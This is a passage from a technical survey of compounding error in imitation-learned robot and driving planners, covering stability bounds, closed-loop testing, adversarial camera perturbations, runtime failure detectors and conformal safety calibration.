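| Ignores it | 1 | 1 cm |
| Moves 5% further out | 1.05 | 2.7 cm |
| Moves back by 2.1 times the deviation | 1.1 | 6.7 cm, switching sides at every step |

If the demonstrations never left the line, all four planners fit them perfectly and have the same training loss, because no demonstration shows what to do at $x = 1$ cm. The network's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

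Cao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SegDiff*, analyse this for a diffusion policy that plans to the next important pose. They use three constants: $L_s$ limits how much one step can enlarge a difference in state, $L_a$ limits how much a difference in action changes the next state, and $L_\pi$ limits how fast the demonstrator's action changes with the state. They assume that the learned policy's action is always within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, and derive

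$$e_{t+1} \le \tilde L\, e_t + L_a\varepsilon, \qquad \tilde L = L_s + L_a L_\pi$$

This has the form of the recursion above, but $\tilde L$ is only an upper limit on the growth factor. It can be very loose because it treats every reaction by the demonstrator as making the deviation worse. In the line example, a demonstrator who corrects half of each deviation has $L_s = L_a = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.5$, so $\tilde L = 1.5$, while the real factor is 0.5. With 1 mm of new error per step, the formula gives an upper limit of 6.6 m on the deviation after 20 steps, although the real deviation never exceeds 2 mm.

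The assumption about $\varepsilon$ also leaves out the main danger, which is that a learned policy may be accurate near the demonstrations but far off elsewhere, where its errors make the deviation grow.

Cao and colleagues then argue that planning to the next pose slows the growth, because within a segment only $L_s$ applies, and $L_s$ is smaller than $\tilde L$. But these are upper limits, and a smaller limit doesn't guarantee slower growth. In the line example, acting without feedback gives $\lambda = 1$, which is worse than the demonstrator's 0.5. Cao and colleagues also compare different quantities. Their figure for ordinary policies is the sum of the deviations at all time steps, which grows with the square of the task length at $\tilde L = 1$, while their figure for SegDiff is the largest single error in predicting a pose. For a task of 300 steps in segments of 50, comparing the largest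 deviation in both cases reduces SegDiff's advantage from a factor of about 900 to a factor of 6. Even the factor of 6 requires the deviation to return to nearly zero at the end of each segment, which is plausible when a gripper closes on an object and centres it, but less so when the arm only pauses.

### Incremental stability

Control theory has a precise version of the condition that $\lambda$ is below 1. A system is incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories converge once they receive the same actions. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use an exponential form. For any two starting states $s_0, s'_0$ and any two sequences of actions,

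$$\lVert s_t - s'_t\rVert \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\lVert s_0 - s'_0\rVert \;+\; C\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\,\lVert a_k - a'_k\rVert$$

with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The first term is the effect of starting in different places, which fades by the factor $\rho$ at each step. The second is the effect of all the differences in action so far, with the oldest counting least. If no action differs by more than $\varepsilon$, this second term stays below $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$ however long the task lasts. The constant $C$ allows for temporary growth. With $C = 3$, a 1 cm deviation may reach 3 cm before it fades, which could be enough for a collision.

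Whether a robot is stable depends on what controls it. It may be stable in open loop, when it receives a fixed sequence of actions, or in closed loop with a demonstrator who notices and corrects errors. Neither guarantees that it is stable with the learned planner in control.

The difference shows up in two kinds of error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues define the on-expert error as the model's squared error in the actions, measured along the demonstrator's trajectories:

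$$J_{\text{demo}} = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat a_t - a_t\rVert^2\Big]$$

The trajectory error compares two separate runs from the same start, one with the model in control and one with the demonstrator:

$$J_{\text{traj}} = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\{1,\ \lVert \hat s_t - s_t\rVert^2 + \lVert \hat a_t - a_t\rVert^2\}\Big]$$

The limit of 1 stops a few runaway trajectories from dominating the average. Training reduces the on-expert error, but the robot's performance depends on the trajectory error. Compounding error is the gap between the two, and it is exponential if the ratio of trajectory error to on-expert error grows like $c^T$ for some $c > 1$.

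If the learned policy and the robot are stable together, the gap stays limited. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the extra cost of execution is then at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2 + L)$$

times the on-expert error, here measured without squaring, for any cost that changes gradually with state and action. $L$ is the largest rate at which the policy's action changes with the state. For $C = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $L = 1$ the factor is 30, and it doesn't grow with the length of the task.

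### Older bounds and why they don't cover robots

Before this work, the standard theory of imitation predicted slower error growth. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the expected loss from imitation errors grows at most with the square of the task length. Suppose a model chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability 0.001 at each step. Over 100 steps it makes 0.1 mistakes on average, and in the worst case each ruins all 100 steps, so the expected loss is at most 10 steps. In a task of 200 steps, the model makes twice as many mistakes and each can ruin twice as many steps, so the limit rises to 40 steps.

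Foster, Block and Misra (2024) improved on this for models that choose from a fixed list of actions, such as the next word in a text. They showed that imitation need not get worse as tasks get longer if the model is trained with the usual loss, which penalises giving the demonstrated choice a low probability.

Both results depend on the model often choosing exactly the demonstrator's action. A robot's actions are continuous, so a model may command 3.01 mm where the demonstrator commanded 3.00 mm, and by this standard it is wrong at nearly every step. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which $n$ samples are enough to learn a curve to within about $1/n$, but the probability of an exact match is still zero. If every step counts as a mistake, the older bound does not rule out failure of the whole task. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error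 can also grow.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

Simchowitz and colleagues then proved that continuous actions can make matters much worse, even in conditions that look safe. In their problems, the robot is incrementally stable on its own and with the demonstrator. The demonstrator is smooth and never acts at random, and the recordings contain no noise. From $n$ demonstrations, a learner can bring the on-expert error down to about $\delta_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. But for any learning method that produces a simple policy, there is a problem in the family on which the execution error is at least

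$$c\,\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\delta_n,\ \frac{1}{M L^2}\right\}$$

A simple policy uses only the current state, responds smoothly to it, and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state. $L$ measures how sharply its average action can change as the state changes, and $M$ measures how sharply that response can bend. The error therefore grows by 5% per step until it reaches a ceiling, which is lower for less smooth policies.

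More demonstrations delay this only slightly. Each extra 14 steps requires halving the on-expert error. If that error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, 14 more steps require four times as many demonstrations. The result holds for any method that learns only from the recordings, including reinforcement learning on recorded data, because it applies to the learned policy, however it was trained.

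#### The two-system argument

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. With the setting that Simchowitz and colleagues used in their simulation, and rounded numbers, the first system is

$$x' = 1.125\,x + 0.1875\,y + a_x, \qquad y' = -0.1875\,x + 0.75\,y + a_y$$

and the second is

$$x' = -0.969\,x + 0.1875\,y + a_x, \qquad y' = 0.75\,y + a_y$$

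The demonstrations in this region start with $x = 0$. The demonstrator commands $a_x = -0.1875\,y$ and $a_y = 0$, which keeps $x$ at zero in both systems. The recordings are therefore identical, so the learner can't use them to determine which system it is in.

A smooth policy that copies this behaviour must command roughly $a_x = kx - 0.1875\,y$ near the origin, where $k$ is its untrained reaction to a deviation in $x$. The deviation then changes by a factor of $|1.125 + k|$ per step in the first system and $|k - 0.969|$ in the second. It shrinks in the first only if $k$ is between −2.125 and −0.125, and in the second only if $k$ is between −0.031 and 1.969, so no value of $k$ makes it shrink in both. The best compromise, $k$ of about −0.08, makes the deviation grow by 4.7% per step in either system.

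The initial deviation comes from another region of the state space, where half of the runs begin. There the demonstrator follows a complicated curve that the learner can't reproduce exactly, and the learner's small error pushes $x$ away from zero. A learner that knew the system's equations could choose a suitable $k$ and avoid the problem.

#### Unstable systems and spread-out demonstrations

The result is worse for robots that are unstable without a controller, such as balancing robots. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some such systems the error at least doubles at each step, up to a constant factor, until it reaches a fixed size. This holds for any policy learned from the demonstrations alone, even one that is random, abrupt or able to remember the past. The proof requires a state with many dimensions, about 43 for a 100-step task, and in one dimension several strategies avoid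 the growth.

Errors also stop growing exponentially when the demonstrations are spread out. In the two-system example, recordings that included small deviations in $x$ would have shown the learner how the demonstrator corrects them. The general result requires the demonstrator's states to have a smooth distribution that spreads in every direction. The demonstrator must also stabilise the robot, which may be unstable by itself. A smooth policy that is accurate across this distribution can't be badly wrong just beside a typical trajectory. The bound on execution error is then proportional to the task length times the on-expert error. Since the on-expert error is a sum over time steps, this allows roughly quadratic growth, much as in the older theory. Recordings of a skilled operator may be too uniform to meet the distribution requirement, which is one reason to add noise during data collection.

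### A simulation in which doing nothing did better

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on the first of the two systems, extended to four dimensions. They used 8,192 demonstrations, ran each policy from 80 starting points for up to 32 steps, and recorded the largest deviation in $x$, which the demonstrator keeps at zero.

The deviation compounded strongly under plain behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to output the demonstrated action by minimising squared error. As the network trained, its error on held-out demonstrations fell but its deviation in execution rose. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better. Diffusion policies that executed chunks of 4 or 8 actions before observing the state again did better still, and their error didn't grow exponentially. But random actions and no action at all both started with larger deviations than the learned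 policies and ended with smaller ones than any of them.

The equations explain why. Without any action, the system is stable because a positive deviation in $x$ pushes $y$ below zero, and the negative $y$ then pulls $x$ back. A policy that copies the demonstrator commands $-0.1875\,y$, which cancels this pull. The demonstrator can safely cancel it because it also corrects $x$ directly, but that correction never appears in the recordings. Random actions also leave the pull in place, since they don't respond to the state. Doing nothing was better only at keeping $x$ small, and it isn't a useful policy because it doesn't perform the demonstrated behaviour.

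Executing chunks helps for a related reason. Within a chunk, the policy doesn't respond to the deviation, so the system's own stability can reduce it. Diffusion's advantage with single actions is harder to explain. Its randomness can vary with the state, which takes it outside the class of simple policies, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe an idealised policy that benefits from this. In a one-dimensional system with an unknown sign, $x' = \pm 1.05\,x + a$, the policy chooses $a = 1.05\,x$ or $a = -1.05\,x$ with equal probability. Each step is equally likely to cancel the deviation or multiply it by 2.1. After 10 steps, only about one run in 1,000 still has a deviation, but that deviation is about 1,700 times its original size. They didn't show that their trained diffusion policy worked this way. If a trained policy did, a few hundred test runs would probably miss its worst failures.

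### How often this happens in practice

The theorems show only that some problems behave this badly. The simulated system was built to be difficult, and the networks were small. Real robots also have low-level controllers that damp some errors. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues point out that when a planner commands positions and a fast controller tracks them, the robot and that controller usually form an incrementally stable system.

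The controller's settings affect how much damping there is. A typical one pulls each joint towards its commanded position with stiffness $K_p$ and resists its speed with damping $K_d$. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, considers a single joint whose commands contain independent random errors of strength $\sigma^2$. In the long run, the variance of the joint's position error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 K_p}{2K_d}$$

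so doubling the damping halves the variance, and doubling the stiffness doubles it. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, found the same pattern in experiments. They converted one set of simulated demonstrations into position commands for a whole grid of controller settings, so that the movements stayed almost the same and only the commands differed. Cloned policies succeeded most often with low stiffness and high damping. As Seo notes, these settings also gave a higher error on held-out demonstrations, so choosing the setting with the lowest on-expert error would have been a mistake.

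This protection has limits. Seo's formula assumes that errors are independent between steps, but a planner in an unfamiliar state may make the same mistake repeatedly. If every command is 1 cm too far left, the joint settles 1 cm too far left whatever its stiffness and damping. The controller also does nothing about an object that slips in the gripper. The planner still reacts to the states the robot reaches, so its targets can get worse and worse even if the controller tracks them accurately. The two-system argument applies to robots that are already stable without a planner.

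*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measures how deviations develop in 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At each tested state, Goyal disturbed one action by about as much as a trained policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted a growth rate to the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. The table gives results along human demonstrations for four of the tasks. "Clearly" means the rate was fast enough to double or halve the gap within the measured period and was consistent across repeated disturbances.

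| Task | Median $\lambda$, 24 steps | Clearly shrank, 24 steps | Clearly grew, 24 steps | Clearly grew, first 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 1.015 | 0.0% | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Moving a can | 1.009 | 2.9% | 15.1% | 60.6% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 1.017 | 1.5% | 27.9% | 62.4% |
| Hanging a tool | 1.026 | 1.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |

Deviations rarely died away, but they didn't keep growing exponentially. Most of the growth came in the first few steps, after which the gap tended to level off without closing. A builder who measures $\lambda$ over eight steps and extrapolates to several hundred will therefore overestimate the growth. Goyal introduced only one disturbance per run, so the experiment doesn't show how errors at every step would combine. If each error roughly doubled and then persisted, 1 mm of new error per step would produce about 20 cm of drift after 100 steps.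 The drift would grow steadily, as at $\lambda = 1$, but with a larger $\varepsilon$.

Goyal repeated the test with trained policies that replanned at every step. Replanning often stopped deviations from clearly growing, but it seldom made them clearly shrink, doing so in only 3 to 88 of the tested states per task. The task-specific diffusion policies in these tests had learned from demonstrations with no examples of recovery, so this result would be expected if their reactions to a deviation were mostly untrained.

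The growth rate also varied widely between states of the same task, so no single $\lambda$ describes a whole run. Suppose a deviation grows by 10% per step during 10 steps of contact, then shrinks by 5% per step during 20 steps of free movement. It reaches 2.6 times its original size by the end of the contact, then falls to 0.93 times by the end of the run. If damage can occur during contact, the final size understates the risk.

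### When drift becomes dangerous

A large deviation isn't always harmful. Trajectory error compares positions at the same time step, so a car that follows its planned path exactly, but one second late at 10 m/s, is 10 m from its planned position throughout. A planner that passes an obstacle on the right when the demonstrator passed on the left also has a large trajectory error, even if the run succeeds. A small deviation can be harmful if it is in the wrong direction. For example, a gripper carrying a cup near the edge of a table may have only 2 cm to spare in one direction and half a metre in the other.

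A deviation becomes unsafe when it crosses a constraint, such as the surface of an obstacle or a limit on force, or when it removes the means of recovery. Seo treats the simplest kind of constraint, in which a run fails if the position error ever reaches $r$. With independent errors, a stable controller and $n$ joints, the probability of failure within $T$ steps is at most

$$2n(T+1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2nv}\right)$$

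where $v$ is an upper limit on the variance of the position error. For one joint with $v = (5\text{ mm})^2$ and 1,000 steps, a margin of 30 mm keeps the probability below 0.004%. With a margin of 15 mm, the formula gives a number above 1 and guarantees nothing. Under these assumptions, halving the margin does far more harm than doubling the length of the task.

A robot can lose the ability to recover well before it collides with anything. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it drifts into a lane with a stationary vehicle 20 m ahead and has no room to swerve, no later plan can prevent the crash. Similarly, a robot arm may push an object out of reach or turn its camera away from the object it has to grasp. The margin to compare with the predicted drift is therefore the distance to the last state from which the robot can still recover, which may be much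 shorter than the distance to the obstacle.

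## Measuring drift in tests and detecting it in operation

To use the distance to the last recoverable state, the builder also needs to know how far the robot drifts, which recorded data can't show. A test on recordings measures only the on-expert error because it puts the planner back on the demonstrator's path before every prediction. If a planner steers 5 cm too far left at every step, the test records an error of 5 cm each time, but when the planner controls the robot, those errors could add up to 5 m after 100 steps.

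An average over recorded situations also doesn't show which errors matter. A car that keeps 20 cm further right than the human driver may have a larger average error than one that brakes late once per drive, although the late braking is far more likely to cause a crash. *ExecDiffuser* cites PDM-Closed, a rule-based driving planner from 2023, as direct evidence that a planner's accuracy against recordings may not reflect how well it drives.

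Simulators can leave out feedback too. The nuPlan benchmark recreates recorded city drives. In its non-reactive mode, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner's car does, while in its reactive mode they respond to the car. On the same set of scenarios, *ExecDiffuser* scored 92.37 out of 100 in the non-reactive mode and 87.11 in the reactive one, while an older diffusion planner scored 89.87 and 82.38. The newer planner's lead grew from 2.5 points to 4.7 when other road users could react.

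### A test procedure

The most direct way to measure drift is to let the planner control the robot and record when the robot first breaks a constraint, such as a minimum clearance or a limit on force. The tester should fix the constraints beforehand and include runs as long as the longest in real use. A planner that plans the whole task at once, as Diffuser does in mazes, needs separate runs at each length, because a longer task changes the plan from the start. Changing the execution horizon also requires new tests, because it can change the success rate considerably.

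A single success rate gives little information about drift. It helps to divide the runs into blocks and count, among the runs still safe at the start of each block, how many break a constraint during it. Suppose 1,000 runs give these results:

| Time steps | Still safe at the start | First violation in this block | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 101–200 | 990 | 20 | 2.0% |
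| 201–300 | 970 | 39 | 4.0% |
| 301–400 | 931 | 74 | 7.9% |

If the failures came from isolated bad plans, the failure rate would stay near 1% per 100-step block, and about 4% of runs would fail within 400 steps. Here 14% fail, which may mean that errors are accumulating or that the end of the task is harder. To find out which, the tester can start new runs from a demonstrator's state at step 300. If only 1% of those fail in the last block, earlier drift is the likely cause.

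After $n$ independent runs with no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, so 100 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

Disturbing the robot deliberately gives information sooner than waiting for a rare error. Early in a run, the tester copies the simulator's state, moves the robot in the copies by 5, 10, 20 and 40 mm, and lets the planner continue from each. The gaps between the copies and the original after 10, 100 and 300 steps show whether deviations shrink. If the 10 mm gap closes and the 20 mm gap widens, the largest deviation the planner can recover from is between 10 and 20 mm. The test needs several directions and several stages of the task, since a planner may correct a sideways error but not an error in height. All runs should start with the same sampling noise, so that the disturbance is the only difference. The tester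 should also count violations, since a large gap can be harmless, as when the planner switches to the other side of an obstacle.

Repeating runs from the same start with different sampling noise helps show whether failures depend on the noise or on the starting state. A success rate of 90% can mean that every starting state fails one time in ten, or that one starting state in ten always fails. Sampling another plan may help in the first case but not in the second. With 100 starting states and 10 runs from each, the two cases are easy to tell apart.

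The five seeds in *ExecDiffuser* are five separately trained models, so the spread between them measures variation from training, not from sampling. The paper's method for calculating confidence intervals is worth copying. One of its tests uses 111,820 planning states from only 1,118 scenarios, and states from the same scenario resemble one another, so the developers resampled whole scenarios. Treating every state as independent could have made the intervals as much as ten times too narrow.

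### Better candidates and a worse choice

*ExecDiffuser* also shows why a test has to follow the plan the car executes. It compares two generators of candidate paths on nuPlan, both with the same selector, which was based on imitation of recorded driving. It scores every candidate by running the 8-second test from a copied state.

| | Original generator | Improved generator |
|---|---|---|
| Best available candidate | 90.33 | 91.36 |
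| Candidate actually chosen | 89.82 | 89.64 |
| Gap | 0.51 | 1.72 |

The better generator produced better paths, but the selector picked the best one 6.8 percentage points less often. The chosen path's score fell by 0.18 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.34), which is small but appeared in all five trained models. It matters more that the candidates improved by more than a point without any benefit to the chosen path.

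Better candidates sometimes raise the chosen path's score. With the final version of the generator, the imitation-based selector chose paths that scored 90.43 on average, higher than before, but the best available scored 92.93, so the gap widened again, to 2.50. A selector trained to judge how candidates would turn out in the current scene cut the gap to 0.62 and raised the closed-loop score by 1.9 points in non-reactive simulation and 3.8 in reactive simulation.

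The length of the test affects how large this problem appears. When the developers drove the same candidates for only half a second, the imitation-based selector's choice was 0.28 points below the best. Scores over different durations aren't strictly comparable, but half a second is too short for most bad choices to have consequences.

### Forcing the first few seconds

A planner that replans ten times a second might correct a bad choice before it does any harm. To test this, *ExecDiffuser* copied the simulator's state and forced the car in each copy to follow the beginning of one candidate plan, the prefix, for 0.5 to 4 seconds. The same full planner then took over in every copy until 8 seconds had passed. The copies differed only in which selector had chosen the prefix.

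| Forced prefix | Score gain from the learned selector | Collisions, imitation / learned | Recovery, imitation / learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.51 | 0.31% / 0.19% | 84.7% / 87.8% |
| 1 s | 0.91 | 0.39% / 0.18% | 82.9% / 88.3% |
| 2 s | 1.42 | 0.51% / 0.21% | 79.8% / 87.1% |
| 4 s | 1.90 | 0.68% / 0.26% | 75.4% / 85.9% |

The recovery column covers only states where at least one of the compared prefixes led to trouble, such as a time to collision of less than 2 seconds. A run counts as recovered if its last 3 seconds had no such trouble. Following a worse path for even half a second still made a measurable difference after 7.5 seconds of identical replanning.

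With a 4-second prefix, the gain was 0.39 points when the car was following a straight road and 2.04 points in unprotected turns, where it has to cross oncoming traffic that no signal holds back. The developers' explanation is that the next plan can usually correct a small error in speed or position on a straight road, whereas a car that pulls out too early in a turn forces others to brake or swerve, and the next plan has to deal with the changed traffic. The candidates in turns may also have differed more from one another to begin with.

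Every test lasts 8 seconds, so a longer prefix leaves the common planner less time to repair the damage. After a 0.5-second prefix, it has 4.5 seconds before the final 3-second check begins; after a 4-second prefix, it has 1 second. Comparing the table's rows therefore doesn't show how fast the harm grows with prefix length, and the developers advise comparing selectors only at the same prefix length. To measure growth, a tester would need to give the planner equal time after every prefix.

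The comparison may also slightly favour the learned selector. The planner that takes over uses the same selector and receives the rest of the forced path as context, so it may continue a path more easily if that selector chose it.

### Disturbances chosen to do harm

Tests with random disturbances can miss a planner's worst weaknesses. *Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) compared two kinds of small changes to the camera image, using the diffusion policies that Chi and colleagues had released. One was random noise, and the other was chosen by an algorithm with full access to the network to make the policy fail. The table gives success rates over 50 runs for four simulated tasks.

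| Task | Clean image | Random noise | One fixed harmful change | Harmful change updated during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a can | 92% | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| Lifting a block | 100% | 100% | 94% | 2% |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 92% | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Hanging a tool | 86% | 82% | 0% | 0% |

With 50 runs per setting, chance could explain the drops in success under random noise, but not those under chosen changes, except in the lifting task, where the fixed change caused only 3 failures. Image patches inserted into the simulated scenes also lowered success, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need access to the camera signal. The researchers traced much of the weakness to the network's image encoder.

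These 2024 results are for policies with no special protection and don't give the failure rate of a current robot, but they do mean that passing a random-noise test is no evidence of security. Protecting the camera signal and the model's weights makes such interference harder, and comparing the camera with an independent sensor can expose some of it. If the policy still outputs the wrong action, a safety limit that doesn't depend on the same image can stop the robot. The runtime detectors below were tested with changed objects, moved cameras and human interference, so their results don't show how well they would detect a deliberate attack.

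### What a runtime detector can observe

Tests can't cover every situation, so a robot also needs a monitor that raises an alarm during operation. Since a diffusion policy doesn't predict states that could be compared with the real ones, recent detectors check its actions, the observations, or both for signs of problems.

#### Plans that contradict each other

A policy that predicts 16 actions and executes 8 makes two predictions for the remaining 8, one before and one after it observes the new state. If the earlier prediction passes an obstacle on the left and the later one passes it on the right, the policy may be failing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of disagreement in a detector called STAC. At each planning step, STAC samples a batch of action sequences, often 256, and measures the statistical distance between the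 old batch and the new one over the steps they share. Comparing batches rather than single samples avoids false alarms when two samples happen to take different good routes. STAC adds up the distances over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, STAC detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 6% of successful runs. With a real robot pushing a chair, it detected 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. But a policy can consistently choose the wrong action, such as putting an object in the wrong place. In tests dominated by such errors, STAC detected only 44% of failures.

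Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model, which assesses from video of the run whether the robot is making progress. Together the two caught 93% of these failures, with about 7 percentage points more false alarms. The model they used took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

#### Unfamiliar observations

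*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which looks mainly for observations unlike those in successful runs. Its best-performing score uses a flow-matching network that has learned to turn noise into observations from successful runs. Run backwards, the network turns an observation into a noise vector. This vector tends to be unusually long for noise when the observation is unfamiliar, so its squared length is the score.

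The score takes about 0.04 seconds to compute, while Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds for STAC with 256 samples, which was too slow for their real robots. They judged detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a builder has to choose a score before seeing the results.

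Unfamiliar scenes can cause false alarms. When the robots had to fold a crumpled towel or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour, thresholds from the original setting sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Thresholds set from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone has to collect those runs first.

#### Requiring two signs at once

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector designed to reduce such false alarms. It raises an alarm only if recent observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain.

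For the observations, FIPER uses two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. On unfamiliar observations their outputs drift apart, and the difference is the score. For the actions, FIPER samples a batch of sequences, divides space into cells, and computes the entropy of the predicted positions at each future step:

$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

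where $p_c$ is the share of samples in cell $c$. If half the samples go left of an obstacle and half go right, each group in a single cell, the entropy is only 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the samples scatter evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. The variance could be larger in the first case, although only the scattered samples suggest that the policy doesn't know what to do.

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps instead of the whole run. Römer and colleagues found that whole-run totals, as in STAC, work as failure detectors largely because failed runs last longer. If a robot doesn't finish, its total keeps growing until the time limit. When using a running total, it is worth checking that it detects failures better than a simple timer does.

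FIPER averaged 78% balanced accuracy across five tasks, compared with 69% for the FAIL-Detect score and 68% for STAC. For each method, the researchers chose the window and threshold type that gave the best results on these same tasks, so all three would probably do somewhat worse on a new task.

### Setting the threshold

All three detectors set their thresholds from successful runs alone, using conformal calibration. In its simplest form, the builder records the highest score in each of $n$ successful runs, sorts these values, and uses the one at position

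$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\delta$ is the permitted rate of false alarms. With 50 runs and $\delta = 0.1$, this is the 46th smallest value. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the old ones, so it exceeds the threshold at most 10% of the time. The argument makes no assumption about the accuracy of the score.

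A lower limit requires more runs. For $\delta = 0.05$, $k$ is larger than $n$ when there are fewer than 19 runs, and then no finite threshold can guarantee the limit. Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues both used only 10 successful runs for their real-robot tasks, so the lowest limit they could guarantee is about 9%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, because a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it. To bound the misses, the builder would need examples of failures that are representative of future ones.

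FIPER's results show how much the choice of threshold matters:

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, one constant threshold each | 59% | 13% | 45% of the time limit |
| Both signs, band calibrated over whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both signs, separate threshold at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either sign, one constant threshold each | 93% | 57% | 20% |

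The 78% headline accuracy comes from the rule in the third row, which the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover. If 5% of successful runs exceed the threshold at each step, different runs can exceed it at different steps. Over 20 independent steps, 64% of successful runs would exceed it at least once. Real scores are correlated from step to step, so the share is smaller but still above 5%.

Even the first two rules exceeded their targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. One likely reason is that many of the successful test runs took place in changed conditions, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The researchers also used the same runs to train and calibrate the observation score, which violates a condition of the proof.

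False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs fail. At the rates in the third row, the detector catches 18 of them but also stops 343 successful runs, so only one alarm in 20 is real. With the band, it catches 14 and stops 157 successful runs. A builder can accept many false alarms if the robot responds by slowing down or making a new plan, but not if a person has to go to the robot each time.

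### How much warning remains

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time to act. The usable warning is

$$t_{\text{violation}} - t_{\text{alarm}} - t_{\text{response}}$$

where the last term is the time the robot needs to reach a safe state. The car that needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s spends 2.5 seconds braking, so an alarm 2 seconds before the crash is too late, even though it counts as a correct detection in the usual statistics.

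Published detection times don't directly measure whether an alarm comes before the failure. FIPER's average alarm came after 30% of the time limit, but the robot may have already dropped the object at 25%. In one of the examples from Xu and colleagues, the alarm came as the part slipped out of the gripper. Such an alarm helps stop the robot from continuing after a failure, but it doesn't prevent the slip. Agia and colleagues state that their method detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them.

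A builder can measure a detector's warning time in closed-loop tests by letting each run continue after the alarm until it violates a constraint or ends. The share of violations that the detector flags early enough for the system to stop is a better basis for choosing a detector than accuracy. If that share is low, the alarm can't serve as the main protection against collisions.

### Why a guarantee for one plan doesn't cover a whole drive

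Conformal calibration can also put a lower limit on a plan's clearance. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, used it to certify a minimum distance between the car and other road users for 4-second driving plans. Their method doesn't change the car's actions, unlike the barrier-function filters used in control.

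They took one planning situation from each of 300 recorded drives. In each, PDM-Closed generated 15 candidate paths, and a fixed procedure chose one and predicted its smallest clearance $\hat m$. The recording then showed where the other road users really went. On 150 of the drives, Chang and Ahmed measured how far each prediction had overestimated the clearance, and found the correction $\hat q$ that was large enough for about 90% of them. For a new plan, the certified clearance is

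$$\hat c = \hat m - \hat q$$

When the prediction used a single likely future for the traffic, the correction was 1.43 m, so a predicted clearance of 2 m was certified as 0.57 m. When it averaged the worst of many sampled futures, the correction was 0.03 m. On the other 150 drives, the real clearance was at least as large as the certified one in 93% to 97% of cases, above the 90% target.

The calculation covers one plan per drive, but a one-minute drive contains 15 successive 4-second plans. If each had an independent 10% chance of breaking its certificate, all 15 would hold in only 21% of drives. The failures aren't independent, and without knowing how they depend on each other, the builder can only add up the chances, which gives a useless upper bound of 150%. Keeping the sum at 10% would require a limit of 0.67% per plan and at least 149 calibration drives. With a new plan every tenth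 of a second, it would require about 6,000 calibration drives.

More data of the same kind would not be enough, because the guarantee depends on new situations resembling the calibration ones. In closed loop, each plan changes the situation from which the planner makes the next one. If the car drifts towards the edge of its lane, the planner starts from positions that may be rare in recorded human driving, and the old correction may be too small there. The certified clearance is also calculated as if the car followed the planned path exactly and other traffic moved as it did around the original driver, so the calibration does not account for execution drift or for how others react to the new plan.

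Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for closed-loop driving. They tested a simpler rule in closed loop on 50 scenarios, replacing the planner's choice when its predicted clearance was negative. This rule was not calibrated, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The average minimum clearance rose from 1.223 m to 1.238 m, a difference too small to count as evidence of greater safety.

They write that extending the guarantee would require calibrating the complete, unchanged driving system on separate drives and accounting for the dependence between plans within each drive. Their theorem already allows for several plans per drive if each drive is scored by its largest overestimate. For a diffusion planner, the calibration drives would have to run in closed loop, and the score would have to use the clearance of the path the car actually took. Changing the sampler, the selector or any emergency manoeuvre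 would require new calibration drives.

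## Choosing how much of each plan to execute

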